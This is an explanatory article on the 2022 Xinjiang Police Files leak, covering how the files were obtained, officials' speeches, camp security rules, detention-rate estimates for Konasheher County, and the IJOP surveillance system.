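# The Xinjiang Police Files: hacked police records and photographs from two Chinese counties

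## How the files were obtained and released

The Xinjiang Police Files are internal Chinese police records, consisting of orders, speech transcripts, spreadsheets, training slides and photographs. An anonymous hacker took them from the computers of two county police forces in Xinjiang, a region in China's far northwest, and passed them to the German researcher Adrian Zenz. Zenz and a group of news organisations published a selection on 24 May 2022. Most of the records date from 2017 and 2018, when the Xinjiang authorities were detaining very large numbers of Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim minorities. The files include the first photographs from inside the region's internment facilities that news organisations had obtained without official permission.

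### The detention campaign

Xinjiang has some 25 million inhabitants. Its largest ethnic group, the Uyghurs, speak a Turkic language and are mostly Muslim. Kazakhs, Kyrgyz and many Han, China's majority ethnic group, also live there, and Han migration into the region fed ethnic conflict. In July 2009, clashes between Uyghurs and Han killed around 200 people in Urumqi, the regional capital. Armed separatists later carried out several attacks, and in May 2014 President Xi Jinping approved a "strike hard" campaign against terrorism, as Gutiérrez and Blanco (2022) recount in *Secret police files on China's repression in Xinjiang* for the Spanish newspaper El País.

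Mass detention came later, under Chen Quanguo, who was the Communist Party's secretary for Xinjiang, the region's most powerful post, from 2016 to 2021. He had held the same post in Tibet since 2011 and had sent party officials there to live in villages and sleep in Tibetan homes. In Xinjiang he did the same with Uyghur households, and every resident had to install a surveillance app, according to *Datenleak gibt einzigartigen Einblick in Chinas brutalen Unterdrückungsapparat*, a report by Epp, Giesen and colleagues (2022) in the German magazine Der Spiegel. From 2017 the police sent people to re-education camps without trial. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) cites estimates by UN and US officials that the camps held as many as a million people in 2018. Other estimates run to nearly two million, and no precise count exists.

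The Chinese government first acknowledged the camps in October 2018. It calls them Vocational Skills Education and Training Centres and says that people attend voluntarily, learn Chinese, the law and a trade, and are free to take leave. Officials have compared the centres to boarding schools.

The Public Security Bureau is the police authority at each level of government, from the county up to the region. It runs the detention centres, which are formally for criminal suspects, and its officers also guarded the re-education camps. Many detentions began with a police data system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). It combines records on each resident, including phone calls, checkpoint data, financial transactions, gym visits and fasting in Ramadan, and flags people as suspicious. Local police receive each flag as a "push notification" and must investigate or detain the person.

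ICIJ found in police briefings from an earlier leak that the platform had flagged hundreds of thousands of people merely for using certain phone apps. Human Rights Watch's *China phone search program tramples Uyghur rights* (2023) reports that a surveillance app that searched phones directly made nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones over nine months in 2017 and 2018. It found files from a police watch list on 1,400 of them, or about one phone in 850.

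### What earlier leaks had revealed

Outsiders already knew a good deal about the camps by 2022 from satellite images, former detainees and a series of leaked documents. In *The Xinjiang Police Files*, the peer-reviewed article that accompanied the release, Zenz (2022) sorts such documents by the level of government that produced them.

The Xinjiang Papers are secret speeches and policy papers from the central government and the regional leadership. They include Xi's own views on Xinjiang and a regional order to "round up all who should be rounded up". The New York Times reported on them in November 2019, but the full text of eleven documents appeared only two years later. The China Cables, which ICIJ also published in November 2019, come from one level lower in the hierarchy. Their main item is a telegram to the whole region signed by Zhu Hailun, then the second most powerful official in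 Xinjiang. It required police posts at the camp gates, guards around the clock and double locks on dormitory doors, and it set a minimum stay of one year.

The Karakax List, published in February 2020, partly explains who ended up in the camps and why, which a camp manual does not. It is an unsigned, undated spreadsheet from a single county that covers the cases of 311 detainees, giving the grounds for internment, an appraisal of the family, and the officials' reasoning about release. The most common ground was breaking the birth-control rules, and many people were interned simply because officials had classed them as "untrustworthy". The Urumqi Police Database, which the American news site The Intercept reported on in January 2021, is far larger, with about 250 million entries from the city and regional police. Zenz nevertheless places it at the lowest level because it consists largely of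 what officers recorded at checkpoints and in local police meetings. Researchers could use it to trace how the police link pieces of data until a person looks suspicious.

Zenz had also obtained about 25,000 files in 2019, without hacking, from chat groups that local officials used. The files included lists of detainees by household, mostly from one county.

Earlier leaks included evidence from both senior and local levels of government, but it came from different places and in different forms, and the lists of detainees had no photographs. The police files range from a speech by the national minister of public security to the attendance sheets of camp guards, and they include photographs. The earlier leaks contained formal orders and edited speeches, whereas several of the new documents are transcripts of recordings in which officials talk to their subordinates far less guardedly.

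### The hack and the handover

The hacker broke into systems of the Public Security Bureaus of Konasheher County, a mostly Uyghur county in Kashgar Prefecture in southern Xinjiang, and Tekes County, in Ili Prefecture in the north. In an interview with Schifrin and Walters for the American broadcaster PBS, *Hacked Chinese government files gives new insights on the mass detention*, Zenz said that an anonymous person contacted him through social media and that he went through the material bit by bit while they corresponded. The hacker set no conditions on how the material could be used, asked for no payment and wished to remain anonymous for safety. Zenz took no part in the hack or the decryption.

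The hacker could open only some of the encrypted files. At least some of the portraits of Konasheher residents were in a locked archive whose name refers to 6,131 "persons in re-education". The hacker recovered most of the images, though several have false colours or only the top of the picture intact. The collection has 5,074 portraits.

Zenz is a senior fellow at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, a think tank in Washington, and was already known for tracing the camps through Chinese government documents such as building tenders and local budgets. The Chinese government has sanctioned Zenz for spreading "lies and disinformation". Axios' *New trove of Xinjiang data includes rare images from inside camps* (2022) describes such measures against researchers and lawmakers as retaliation for US and EU sanctions on Chinese officials over Xinjiang. The foundation is not neutral, and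 its summary of the leak, *Xinjiang Police Files*, ends with demands that include sanctions on named officials and a UN resolution condemning genocide. This doesn't make the files false, but everyone who has worked with them received them through one researcher with a declared position, so it matters that journalists and outside specialists ran their own checks.

Zenz received more than ten gigabytes of data in tens of thousands of files. The oldest date from the 2000s and the latest from the end of 2018. The Konasheher files include spreadsheets with personal details of about 286,000 people, nearly the county's whole population, along with the portraits and the standing instructions for police in a re-education camp. The Tekes files include the transcripts of two speeches by Chen Quanguo and the photographs from inside a detention centre. The collection also contains slide shows that teach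 officers how to handcuff and search a suspect, and a confidential four-page order from Ili Prefecture on how to watch a group of European diplomats who toured Xinjiang in the summer of 2018. The foundation counts over 7,000 images in total.

### Publication and privacy

Zenz shared the collection with a group of media partners early in 2022. He writes of 13 outlets, while Der Spiegel and El País give 14 because they count ICIJ, which is a network of reporters rather than a newspaper or broadcaster. ICIJ's *UK, US and Germany say Xinjiang Police Files offer 'shocking' new evidence* describes the group as "ICIJ and 13 news organizations". The thirteen were BBC News, Der Spiegel, Bayerischer Rundfunk, Le Monde, El País, L'Espresso, USA Today, NHK World, Mainichi, YLE, Dagens Nyheter, Aftenposten and Politiken. They published on the same day as Zenz's article, during a visit to China by the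 UN human rights chief.

The foundation put only part of the collection online. Its website offered the portraits and descriptions of the 2,884 photographed people whose detention Zenz could confirm from the spreadsheets, along with dozens of police slide shows and scans of government documents. The University of Vienna hosts the originals of the documents that Zenz's article cites, some with English translations. Zenz blacked out parts of the spreadsheets that list the people in the portraits and withheld others "for privacy reasons", though researchers could ask for them.

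The protection of people's identities was uneven. The portraits in the Vienna archive keep their original file names, each of which begins with the person's national ID number, and that number includes their date of birth. News outlets also differed in how much they revealed. Der Spiegel gave only the initial of the surname for prisoners whose cases it described, while El País printed a full name and age under a mugshot.

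The people in the portraits could not consent to publication. The Chinese police already have every record in the collection, so they learn nothing new about a prisoner from its release. Publication is more likely to endanger families, if a photograph prompts relatives abroad to start asking questions. Amnesty International's *Families of missing Uighurs terrified to search for their loved ones* (2019) describes people in Xinjiang who would not help with a search because they feared being sent to the camps next. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Fading Ties* supports that fear, citing a leaked government database in which officials gave "overseas communications" with relatives as a cause for internment.

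Within weeks of the release, Uyghur families abroad who had heard nothing about relatives for years were going through the portraits one by one. Radio Free Asia's *Uyghurs abroad in shock after finding relatives listed in leaked police files* describes Abdurrahman Qasim, a Uyghur in Turkey who looked at more than a thousand faces before recognising a former cellmate.

### The search tool

In February 2023 the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation made such searches much easier with its Xinjiang Person Search Tool. Visitors enter a name in Chinese characters or an ID number and see what the police had on file. The fullest records include a photograph, the reason for detention, the place, the sentence and the person's state of health. According to the foundation's *VOC Launches Person Search Feature Based on the Xinjiang Police Files*, the tool contains 5 million records on about 750,000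 people in 48 counties. Relatives can use an attached form to send complaints to the UN's human rights experts.

These numbers are much larger than those of May 2022 because Zenz's team had kept working through the collection. The 2022 article draws on 454 spreadsheets, while the search tool draws on more than 11,000. Wright and Watson's CNN article, *'The darkness of not knowing disappears'*, puts the total at about 830,000 people. Radio Free Asia's *New search tool helps Uyghurs discover fate of missing loved ones* explains that coverage is complete only for Konasheher and Tekes and patchy for the other counties.

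The tool also let anyone search by name for an individual's details from police spreadsheets, which Zenz had withheld from the first release on privacy grounds. Zenz's reason was that Uyghurs were desperate for "any piece of information about their loved ones". Copies soon spread further. Abduweli Ayup, a Uyghur writer in Norway, posted photographs of detainees on Facebook, and through them Abduweli Tursun, a trader in Istanbul, learned of the tool. Tursun cannot read Chinese, but with help from people who can, he found that two brothers and a sister were serving long prison terms. One brother had received 18 years for sending him money.

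One Uyghur exile in Britain chose not to search the records for a sister, telling The China Project that this at least kept hope alive (*A search engine for disappeared Uyghurs*, 2023). Another, in Istanbul, searched for a father and found almost nothing. The records end in 2018, so they cannot show whether a prisoner is still alive.

Not everyone in the database is a detainee, and police entries can be plainly wrong. Yang (2023), in *How a search tool offers overseas Uyghurs harrowing insights*, spoke to Marhaba Yakub Salay, who found no entry for a sister in prison but did find one for a nephew the police had never detained. Police had marked the boy at the age of 12 as a "highly suspicious accomplice" in security and terrorism cases, and linked him to travel in countries such as Egypt and Afghanistan. Salay said the only foreign country he had visited was Malaysia, to see family.

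## What the speeches and police instructions ordered

The most senior official whose words appear in the files is Zhao Kezhi, then China's minister of public security. He toured Xinjiang for five days in June 2018 with officials from the justice, finance and planning ministries, and on 15 June he addressed the region's leaders in Urumqi. The transcript is headed "secret". In *Speech Given While Listening to the Report on Public Security*, Zhao (2018) praised the regional government at length, described the threats he thought remained, and promised more money and staff from Beijing.

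### The five-year plan and the "two million"

Chen Quanguo's government was following a five-year plan that began in 2017. Zhao summarised its goals as stabilising Xinjiang in one year, consolidating the results in two, making stability normal in three and reaching "comprehensive stability" in five. He considered the first stage a success. He said that police had destroyed more than 20,000 "dangerous terrorist gangs" since 2017, 5.5 times the total for the previous ten years, and that there had been no terrorist violence for 13 months. He also said that the IJOP and other data systems had allowed police to destroy 99.9 percent of such gangs before they could act, which would mean that almost none of the 20,000 had carried out an attack.

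Zhao also listed re-education as a success. He said that the camps were removing extremist ideas and that this work "must be adhered to for a long time". But he wanted to bring the management of the camps "into the orbit of legalization", so the minister apparently did not think that the law fully covered mass internment, which had been under way for more than a year.

Zhao then described two groups as a danger. He said separatism, pan-Turkism (the idea that Turkic peoples belong together politically) and pan-Islamism (the same idea about Muslims) had influenced two million people across Xinjiang. In southern Xinjiang, he said, extremist religious thought had "severely influenced" more than two million.

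In an article for the online magazine ChinaFile, Zenz argues that these figures support his estimate that China had interned between one and two million people by the late 2010s. Zhao was worried about what people in both groups thought, but did not accuse either group of violence. Chinese officials regularly presented re-education as the cure for such thoughts, so Zenz infers that the authorities wanted to intern people like these. He adds that Zhao mentioned "excess detentions" four times, that satellite images show a building boom in the second half of 2018, and that the detention rate in the Konasheher spreadsheets fits his earlier estimates for the whole region.

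Zhao did not say that the authorities had interned either group or planned to, and he gave no total for the number of people they held. Zenz concedes this and accepts that the two groups must overlap. But he thinks the overlap could be small, because some 3.5 million Uyghurs, Kazakhs and Kyrgyz lived in northern Xinjiang and could have made up the whole first group of two million. That is possible, but nothing in the speech indicates that the first group lived there. A farmer in Kashgar could belong to both groups, and everyone in the first group could even be in the second. The round figures also look more like a threat assessment than a count of people.

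The overcrowding is better evidence, since it concerns people who were actually locked up. But according to a translator's note, the term Zhao used for the overcrowded places is short for "prisons and detention centres", and it doesn't formally include the re-education camps. The few prisoner numbers in the speech are far below a million. In 2017 the regional prisons sent 27,000 inmates to prisons of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state-owned economic and paramilitary organisation, and building work was to add space for 57,300 more prisoners by the end of 2018. The speech is compatible with Zenz's estimate, but the estimate depends on the spreadsheets and the satellite images.

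Other files come closer to an order to intern a whole class of people. Some spreadsheets have a category of "500,000 untrustworthy persons", and an April 2018 township notice stated that "all those who are untrustworthy must be detained for re-education". Zenz suspects that the 500,000 were part of a larger "untrustworthy" group.

### Xi Jinping's reported order

Guo Shengkun, a member of the Communist Party's Politburo, visited Xinjiang in April 2017 to look into problems with prison building and detention. According to Zhao, Xi Jinping responded with "important instructions" to increase staff, enlarge capacity and invest more "within the set time frame". Zhao said that in response the ministries had created 1,300 new prison posts in 2017, sent 1,200 police officers to the detention centres and 2,500 more to the prisons, and backed 35 building projects at a cost of about 4.5 billion yuan.

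Zenz told PBS that, according to this speech, Xi knew that "the camps are overcrowded" and had called for more and larger ones. Zhao's text does not fully support this, because the measures he listed under Xi's order all concern prisons and detention centres. He separately mentioned the cost of re-education camps, prisons and border posts, and promised to study it and increase support. Chen's standard list of places that needed "absolute security" named the training centres as well as prisons and detention centres, which suggests that officials did not normally mean the camps when they mentioned only prisons and detention centres.

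Even on this narrower reading, the order is important because Xi learned that Xinjiang was detaining more people than it had room for and responded by expanding capacity. Amnesty International's *Leaked Chinese government documents* recounts earlier leaked speeches in which Xi demanded "absolutely no mercy", but those leaks contained no direct statement by him about mass internment in re-education camps. There is still no such statement, because Zhao's quotation is about capacity and is second-hand. But Xi had approved the minister's tour, and the minister presented the camps as part of the "de-extremification" that Xi had called for, so it is hard to see how Xi could have been unaware of them. Zhao's praise of Xi's wisdom proves little, since Chinese officials have to credit their leader with every success, but a specific order with posts and budgets attached is much stronger evidence.

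### Chen Quanguo's two speeches

Chen was blunter than Zhao. On 28 May 2017 he spoke to officials by video link and scolded the police of Kizilsu, a prefecture in southern Xinjiang, for being too soft when making arrests. In Zenz's translation, he told police to arrest people "as soon as they see them", especially those returning from abroad, and to treat them like serious criminals, with handcuffs, blindfolds and, if necessary, ankle shackles. Police were to shoot dead any detainee who ran even a few steps to escape. Chen boasted that 100,000 police were out hunting suspects.

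Lower levels of government adopted the part about restraints. An Ili Prefecture police plan of 31 August 2017 forbade officers to be lax with shackles and hoods, for instance by leaving part of a detainee's face uncovered. Police documents call the combination of hood, handcuffs and shackles the "Three Wears". Zenz found no mention of the practice on the websites of other Chinese provinces. He compares it with a 2004 court directive from Henan Province on escorting gangsters and murderers, which required at least two armed guards per suspect but not hooding and shackling.

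Former detainees confirm that police hooded and handcuffed people. Omir Bekali, whom police arrested when he came from Kazakhstan to visit family, testified that they handcuffed him, put a black hood over his head and told him that "they did this to everyone". Escorts also hooded and handcuffed a student who had returned from the United States, but they left off the shackles and told him that this was lenient.

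In the same speech, Chen called the internment system "humane". He said detainees had air conditioning and meat every day, and those who behaved well could have visitors stay for two days. But the "bottom line", he said, was that detainees could not be let out. He warned that some might not be properly transformed "even after 3 or 5 years". He also said that many of the people now causing trouble had already been through re-education classes, and that some who had served years in detention after the 2009 riots had killed people once they were free.

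Radio Free Asia's *Leaked documents show China's careful coordination of Uyghur repression* cites a passage that is hard to reconcile with this. People with sentences of under five years were to study law and Chinese and go free once they reached a satisfactory level, however long that took. Only unauthorised imams and "two-faced" (disloyal) officials were to stay locked up indefinitely. In practice, the authorities released some detainees and gave many others long prison terms. Zenz suggests that the doubts Chen expressed here may have led to the sentencing. If so, those doubts were there from the start, because builders had only recently begun work on the new camp in Konasheher when Chen spoke.

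Chen gave his second speech to a meeting of regional officials on 18 June 2018, three days after Zhao's. He said Xi had sent him "in order to make a stable Xinjiang arise", and that economic growth came second or third. He also said the strike hard campaign would continue for another five years, and that policing would become less visible over time, though the number of police would not fall.

In Zenz's fuller account of this speech, Chen used the phrase "first kill and then report" about unrest on the scale of the 2009 Urumqi riots. He thought the authorities should have opened fire during those riots. Gutiérrez and Blanco instead present the phrase as advice to guards about inmates who attack a camp. Chen's order about the camps comes several pages earlier, where he says that guards must "resolutely" shoot at anyone who moves against an internment facility. Neither order is about an unarmed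 detainee who runs away, a case Chen had dealt with in 2017.

### The rules for the Konasheher camps

The police instructions from Konasheher County turned such demands into routines. Most concern one camp, the Konasheher New Vocational Skills Education and Training Centre, which had four large four-storey buildings, a high outer wall and several watchtowers. The instructions implement the region-wide telegram in the China Cables, which had called for measures to prevent escapes during classes, meals, toilet breaks, washing, medical treatment and family visits. They cover each of these situations.

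The camp held 3,722 people in August 2018. Its staff lists show 54 regular police, three of them on loan elsewhere, and 280 auxiliary police, or about one officer for every eleven detainees. The New Arab's *China police 'shoot to kill' disobedient Uyghurs in internment camps* gives a BBC count of more than 366, which hardly changes the ratio. All six officers in charge were Han, while 258 of the 280 auxiliaries were Uyghurs. A plan for a camp in Tekes lists each officer's weapon and shows a similar ethnic division. Only officers with Han names had guns, and those with minority names had batons, shields or U-shaped forks for pinning people down.

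At the second Konasheher camp, in an industrial park, 331 police guarded 4,528 people in September 2018. The guards kept 1,954 of them under "strict management", the harsher of two regimes, and had recruited 446 detainees as informants.

Guards in the watchtowers of the new camp had sniper rifles and tripod-mounted machine guns. The machine guns were for "suppressive fire" against intruders, so the planners were thinking of an attack from outside as well as a breakout. On the ground, a "strike group" of 27 ran armed patrols to "intimidate" the detainees. Its members also guarded lessons, carrying shields, batons and handcuffs.

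If someone tried to escape during outdoor activities, the police had to follow a fixed sequence:

1. Staff report the incident to the county leadership and seal off the whole camp.
2. The 19 guards at the entrance block the public road outside.
3. Two armed teams, of 18 and 11 members, surround the detainees and order them to stop.
4. If the detainees do not obey, the police can fire a warning shot.
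5. If they still do not obey, the police shoot them dead.

Accounts differ over the fourth step, the warning shot. CSW's *Newly revealed 'Xinjiang police files' detail mass detention of Uyghurs* (2022), from a Christian human rights charity, repeats the BBC's reading that police "must" fire one first, while Zenz has "can", which makes it optional. In both readings, the camp rules put at least a spoken command before the shooting, unlike Chen's order to shoot anyone who runs a few steps. The last step is still to shoot, and Zenz found no instruction to try anything milder first, such as aiming at the legs. Camp police in Tekes did have anti-riot guns that could fire non-lethal rounds, but their plan for disturbances was to "decisively carry out armed strikes".

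Sick detainees needed permission from the camp's leadership to go to hospital. Two police officers, an official and a member of the medical staff had to accompany the patient, who wore restraints. Zenz thinks this procedure may be one reason former detainees so often report that staff ignored urgent medical needs.

Detainees could speak to their families by video for ten minutes every ten days, in a room with metal security doors. One guard recorded the conversation. The day before, the camp contacted the family's village committee about the detainee. If the call or the detainee's mood seemed "abnormal", staff were to "take corresponding measures". Detainees under strict management came to the room in handcuffs, with three guards. Adilbek, a Kazakh farmer held elsewhere in Xinjiang, said guards brought him hooded and handcuffed to a family visit in person, then took off the hood and cuffs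 and put down their clubs so that his relatives would not see them. The guards had told him not to cry and to speak well of the camp.

The strictest rules were for moving people. On 8 October 2018, the industrial park camp planned to transfer 505 detainees, called "students" in the plan, to the county's Communist Party school. Both men and women were to wear shackles and hoods, with their hands cuffed behind their backs, and each was to have two escorts. Armed police would accompany the buses, and every police station on the route had a role. The plan is hard to reconcile with the official description of the camps as boarding schools. Amazhan Seiit, a former detainee, described the same treatment on a transfer between facilities: "This was just for 'study,' right? But we were being treated like real criminals".

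Some of the instructions are milder. Staff had to read new arrivals their legal rights and the camp rules, and give them a health check. A document on meals states that detainees will "eat enough according to the standard" and receive sufficient medical attention, and that staff will respect the customs of ethnic minorities. These rules are some evidence that Chen's talk of humane treatment was not only for outsiders, because they come from internal papers and not from a press release.

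But former detainees remember starvation rations and food they could hardly eat. The officials' own papers also cast doubt on Chen's account. He spoke of air conditioning, but the Ili police plan of August 2017 provided for mechanical ventilation, boiled water and mung bean soup against the summer heat.

### From order to practice

A rule about shooting does not prove that anyone was shot, just as a rule about good food does not prove that the food was good. The evidence that police followed their instructions varies by instruction. It is strong for hooding and shackling, because former detainees from different places describe both and photographs of drills in Tekes show guards practising them. In his article, Zenz reports no case of police shooting a detainee who ran, and he notes that no camp survivor has testified about a successful escape. The guards may never have had occasion to use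 the rule, or they may have used it and the record is elsewhere.

Officials probably took their larger orders seriously, since their superiors held them to account for small details. In July 2018 the Konasheher police punished Wang Ruilei, a 23-year-old watchtower officer, with three days' confinement. He disliked the canteen food and had ordered a chicken dish, then switched off the surveillance system to hide the delivery. That set off an alarm at the prefecture's command centre, which controlled every camera in the prefecture's re-education camps. The same year, an inspection team reprimanded the county because a township had been eight days late in looking into the case of a nursing mother whose one-year exemption from internment had run out.

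### Exaggerated fear or a cover for assimilation

Zenz now argues, after reading the transcripts, that the leaders sincerely believed in the terrorist threat but exaggerated it enormously, which he calls political paranoia. He takes the idea from the historian Dirk Moses and other scholars of genocide, who apply it to governments that attack a whole group pre-emptively because they have wildly misjudged the danger it poses. Zenz had previously shared the view of many scholars of Xinjiang that the government's talk of terrorism was a pretext for assimilating the Uyghurs into the Han majority.

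The state's paranoia began with real attacks by a small number of Uyghurs. At first it treated people who used violence against it as enemies. Later it included anyone who might do so, and because the police could not tell who that was, they came to suspect everyone whose loyalty they could not confirm. In June 2018, the police chief of Ili Prefecture said the answer was to put untrustworthy people "in a trustworthy place". But the state also saw a camp full of people it distrusted as dangerous, so it considered machine guns necessary to guard it.

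This explains the extreme security better than a mere pretext does. A government that knew its detainees were harmless would have little reason to order snipers to surround them, especially in secret instructions that no foreigner was meant to read. Zhao similarly took 13 months without an attack as proof that the campaign was working, yet insisted that it "must not be relaxed in the slightest", so it is hard to think of any news from Xinjiang that would have persuaded him to stop.

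However, the officials may not have believed everything they said behind closed doors. Chen was giving orders to subordinates and may have exaggerated the danger to get results. Lower-ranking officials had to repeat the approved phrases whatever they thought.

Sincere fear does not rule out assimilation, and Zenz accepts that the older explanation is partly right. He told Gutiérrez and Blanco that the camps were meant to break the Uyghurs' loyalty to "their culture, history, their Turkic heritage". Scholars writing for CSIS, a think tank in Washington, note that Chen mentioned the camps only once in an October 2017 speech, while setting out a campaign to "cut off the roots" of religious and cultural teaching outside state control. Zhao used nearly the same words. The officials had defined the threat so broadly that removing it would also remove much of ordinary Uyghur life. In May 2017 Chen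 boasted that a million children in "bilingual" kindergartens had learned Chinese very well, and counted this as a contribution to long-term stability.

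## What the spreadsheets and photographs show about detainees

The Konasheher spreadsheets often record who was in custody, where and why, which makes it possible to count detainees in that one county. Neither Zhao nor Chen said how many people Xinjiang was holding.

### The detention rate in Konasheher

Zenz's team wrote a script to extract ID numbers and any detention details from 454 spreadsheets, nearly all from 2017 and 2018. It identified about 301,000 different people, including 282,492 non-Han residents of Konasheher, 184,803 of them adults.

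The script then looked for signs that an adult was in a camp, a detention centre or a prison. A sign could be a date of detention, a reason for it, the name of a facility or the length of a sentence. Zenz calculated the rate in two ways:

- At least one sign: 23,447 ÷ 184,803 = 12.7 percent
- At least two signs: 22,762 ÷ 184,803 = 12.3 percent

About one non-Han adult in eight was in some form of custody, whether the count requires one sign of custody or two. Requiring the second sign removes only 685 people, so few cases depend on a single entry. But Zenz doesn't say that the two signs had to come from different spreadsheets, and a clerk who filled in the wrong row could have produced both.

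Zenz concedes that the script wrongly counts some people as detained and misses others. He calls the number of errors "relatively limited" but gives no error rate. The records of Tunsagul Nurmemet, a 21-year-old mother, show how a false positive could arise. They list 18 August 2017 as the date of her detention, but also state that police did not keep her because she was nursing a baby. A script that searches for dates would count her anyway, although she did belong in the count by the end of the year, when she received a 16-year prison sentence. The script probably also missed detainees whose records were in files the hacker could not open. The spreadsheets span about two years, so the total may include some people who had left custody before others entered it.

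A separate count by the Xinjiang Victims Database, an online record of individual detainees, came close to Zenz's. Its compilers used a master list of more than 275,000 Konasheher residents and other documents from the county. In *An estimate on the number of children separated from parents*, they report that 21,809 people had spent a prolonged period in detention since January 2017. That is about 950 fewer than Zenz's lower figure, and they consider their count conservative. The agreement is good evidence that Zenz's script counted properly, but it can't reveal mistakes the officials made, because both counts rely on records from the county's authorities.

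Many of these people were in prison rather than a camp. The county's two main camps held about 8,000 detainees in August 2018, roughly a third of Zenz's total. A list leaked to the Xinjiang Victims Database in 2021 names more than 10,000 prisoners from Konasheher, the vast majority of them sentenced in 2017. The two kinds of custody also overlapped. Tunsagul Nurmemet, for example, appeared on a list of camp detainees in the spring of 2018, months after she was sentenced.

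Zenz writes that Konasheher county's combined rate of internment and imprisonment was over 64 times China's national imprisonment rate. The county figure includes people in camps and detention centres, while the national figure, as he notes, leaves out people in detention centres. The ratio is smaller when only imprisonment is compared. The Associated Press calculated from a leaked list that 3,789 of every 100,000 Konasheher residents had prison sentences, against 122 for China as a whole, according to the technology news site Mind Matters (2022). That is 31 times the national rate, and still the highest known imprisonment rate in the world.

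### From one county to all of Xinjiang

In 2019, Zenz had estimated that between 900,000 and 1.8 million people had at some point been in internment, or 7.7 to 15.4 percent of adults from the region's Turkic and Hui minorities (the Hui are Chinese-speaking Muslims). Dividing either number by its percentage gives the adult population he was assuming:

- 900,000 ÷ 0.077 = about 11.7 million
- 1.8 million ÷ 0.154 = about 11.7 million

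If the Konasheher rate of 12.3 percent applied to all of them, the total would be about 1.4 million. Zenz writes more cautiously in ChinaFile that the county's rate suggests a figure "at or above one million".

The Konasheher rate also matches his earlier range less closely than it appears to, because the rate includes thousands of sentenced prisoners. Radio Free Asia's *Expert Says 1.8 Million Uyghurs, Muslim Minorities Held in Xinjiang's Internment Camps* presents the upper figure of that range as an estimate for the camps.

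A larger problem is that Konasheher is not representative of Xinjiang. More than 90 percent of its people are Uyghurs, and it lies in the south, which officials considered the most dangerous part of the region. The 11.7 million also include Kazakhs, Hui and the Uyghurs of the north. The Xinjiang Victims Database cites some evidence that mass detention ended sooner in central and northern Xinjiang, and reports that police in the north sometimes spared one parent to look after the children. For these reasons its compilers apply Konasheher's figures only to the four southern prefectures. In villages and townships there with complete data, between 5 and 15 percent of all residents, including children, were in detention.

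A rough calculation shows that the total number of detainees in Xinjiang depends heavily on the detention rate in the north. The four southern prefectures have about 9.2 million Uyghurs. If 65 percent of them are adults, as among Konasheher's non-Han residents, and 12.3 percent of those adults were in custody, the south alone accounts for about 740,000 detainees. The total for Xinjiang reaches one million if the authorities also held about 4.6 percent of the other 5.7 million minority adults. A total of 1.4 million would require a much higher rate among that group.

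The database's compilers used the same master list to identify 3,772 children in Konasheher who had lost both parents, or their only parent, to detention or, in a very small number of cases, to a violent incident in 2013. These children made up 4.2 percent of the county's non-Han minors. At the same rate, the four southern prefectures would have had about 143,000 such children. Where the compilers knew the dates and type of detention, the most common sequence was a long prison sentence for the father in 2017 and a camp for the mother the next year. The children usually went to boarding schools or relatives, or had to fend for themselves.

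### Grounds for detention

The IJOP had recommended just over 10,000 of the 23,447 detained adults, about 43 percent, for detention or closer examination. Zenz reports no such recommendation for the rest, so the platform was a major route into custody but apparently not the only one. He also gives no figure for people whom the platform flagged but the police left alone, so it is impossible to say how often a flag led to detention. The leadership valued the system, and in June 2018 Chen told officials that Beijing was still helping to upgrade it to a "world-class level", ICIJ reports.

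The county's intake guidelines also listed 21 categories of people. Some sound like ordinary police matters, such as posing a danger to national security. Others covered people who had returned from abroad or had some connection to a foreign country, and the husbands of women whose pregnancies broke family-planning rules. Another document lists using Zapya, a phone file-sharing app, as a reason for detention. Officials suspected that people used it to exchange religious or "extremist" material. Some Zapya users were sent to re-education or prison, while others were only "under review".

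People could receive long prison sentences for religious practice alone. One spreadsheet lists 330 people "subjected to strike hard because of religion", for acts such as studying the Quran. An older man on the list, Tursun Kadir, received 13 years. His case file includes the accusation that he "grew a beard under the influence of religious extremism" between August 2014 and April 2017. He no longer had the beard when police photographed him in the detention centre.

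The formal charge often concealed the actual grounds. Ghulam Tursun, a father of four, received almost 11 years for "disturbing the social order", but the same spreadsheet row mentions "illegal study of the scriptures" and having one more child than allowed. Tunsagul Nurmemet received 16 years for gathering a crowd to disrupt social order and for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". Zenz thinks that she, as a nursing mother, is unlikely to have done either. Her age and her baby don't prove her innocent, but the charges are too broad to show much about what she did.

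Some reasons for detention were even vaguer. Police detained a 32-year-old woman for re-education in July 2017 because of "unusual nightly activities" and because her phone was "frequently turned off", according to ChinaFile. She was one of the "500,000 untrustworthy persons".

### The case of Rahile Omer

Rahile Omer is the youngest detainee in the portraits. Zenz pieced together her case from several spreadsheets, which show how a flag, a category and a family connection could combine in one detention.

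Police detained Rahile's father, a government official, and her mother on 3 July 2017. They left Rahile alone at first because, according to a note, she was "14 years old, a non-adult student". But the IJOP had flagged her as a "Type 12 person", the category for people connected to an existing police case. Police detained her as well on 28 September 2017, when she was still 14.

Officers photographed her at a village police post on 20 March 2018. By then, the records listed her as in "re-education" at the industrial park camp. According to the records, her father was in the same camp, under the harsher "strict management" regime, and had been "provisionally sentenced". He was also classed as Type 12. Her mother was sentenced to six years in prison for disturbing the social order and was instead classed as Type 4, the category for people who hold "Wahhabist ideology" (a strict form of Islam)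 and engage in extremist speech and practice.

Zenz considers the mismatch between the mother's charge and her category a sign of how arbitrary the system was. A simpler explanation is that the police may have regarded the mother as the main suspect and linked her husband and daughter to her case. None of the records that Zenz cites accuses Rahile of doing anything herself, and the exemption for her age lasted less than three months.

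### Hikvision cameras and the IJOP

The files also contain examples of how the IJOP found people. IPVM, an American trade publication on surveillance technology, searched them for traces of Hikvision, the Chinese company that makes more surveillance cameras than any other. Hikvision's state-owned parent company built the IJOP.

Axios' *Hikvision cameras help Xinjiang police ensnare Uyghurs* (2022) describes a case that IPVM found in the Konasheher police documents from 2018. A Hikvision camera recorded the number plate of a Uyghur man's car. The system checked the plate against a database, matched it to the driver's ID number, and alerted the nearest police station, marking the man for "immediate arrest" because he had links abroad. In *Surveillance Tech Series*, a briefing for the Uyghur Human Rights Project, Setiwaldi (2023) adds that the police report has a field labelled "Hikvision Device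 ID", and that a second report, from Kashgar, describes border officers using a Hikvision device to stop a vehicle.

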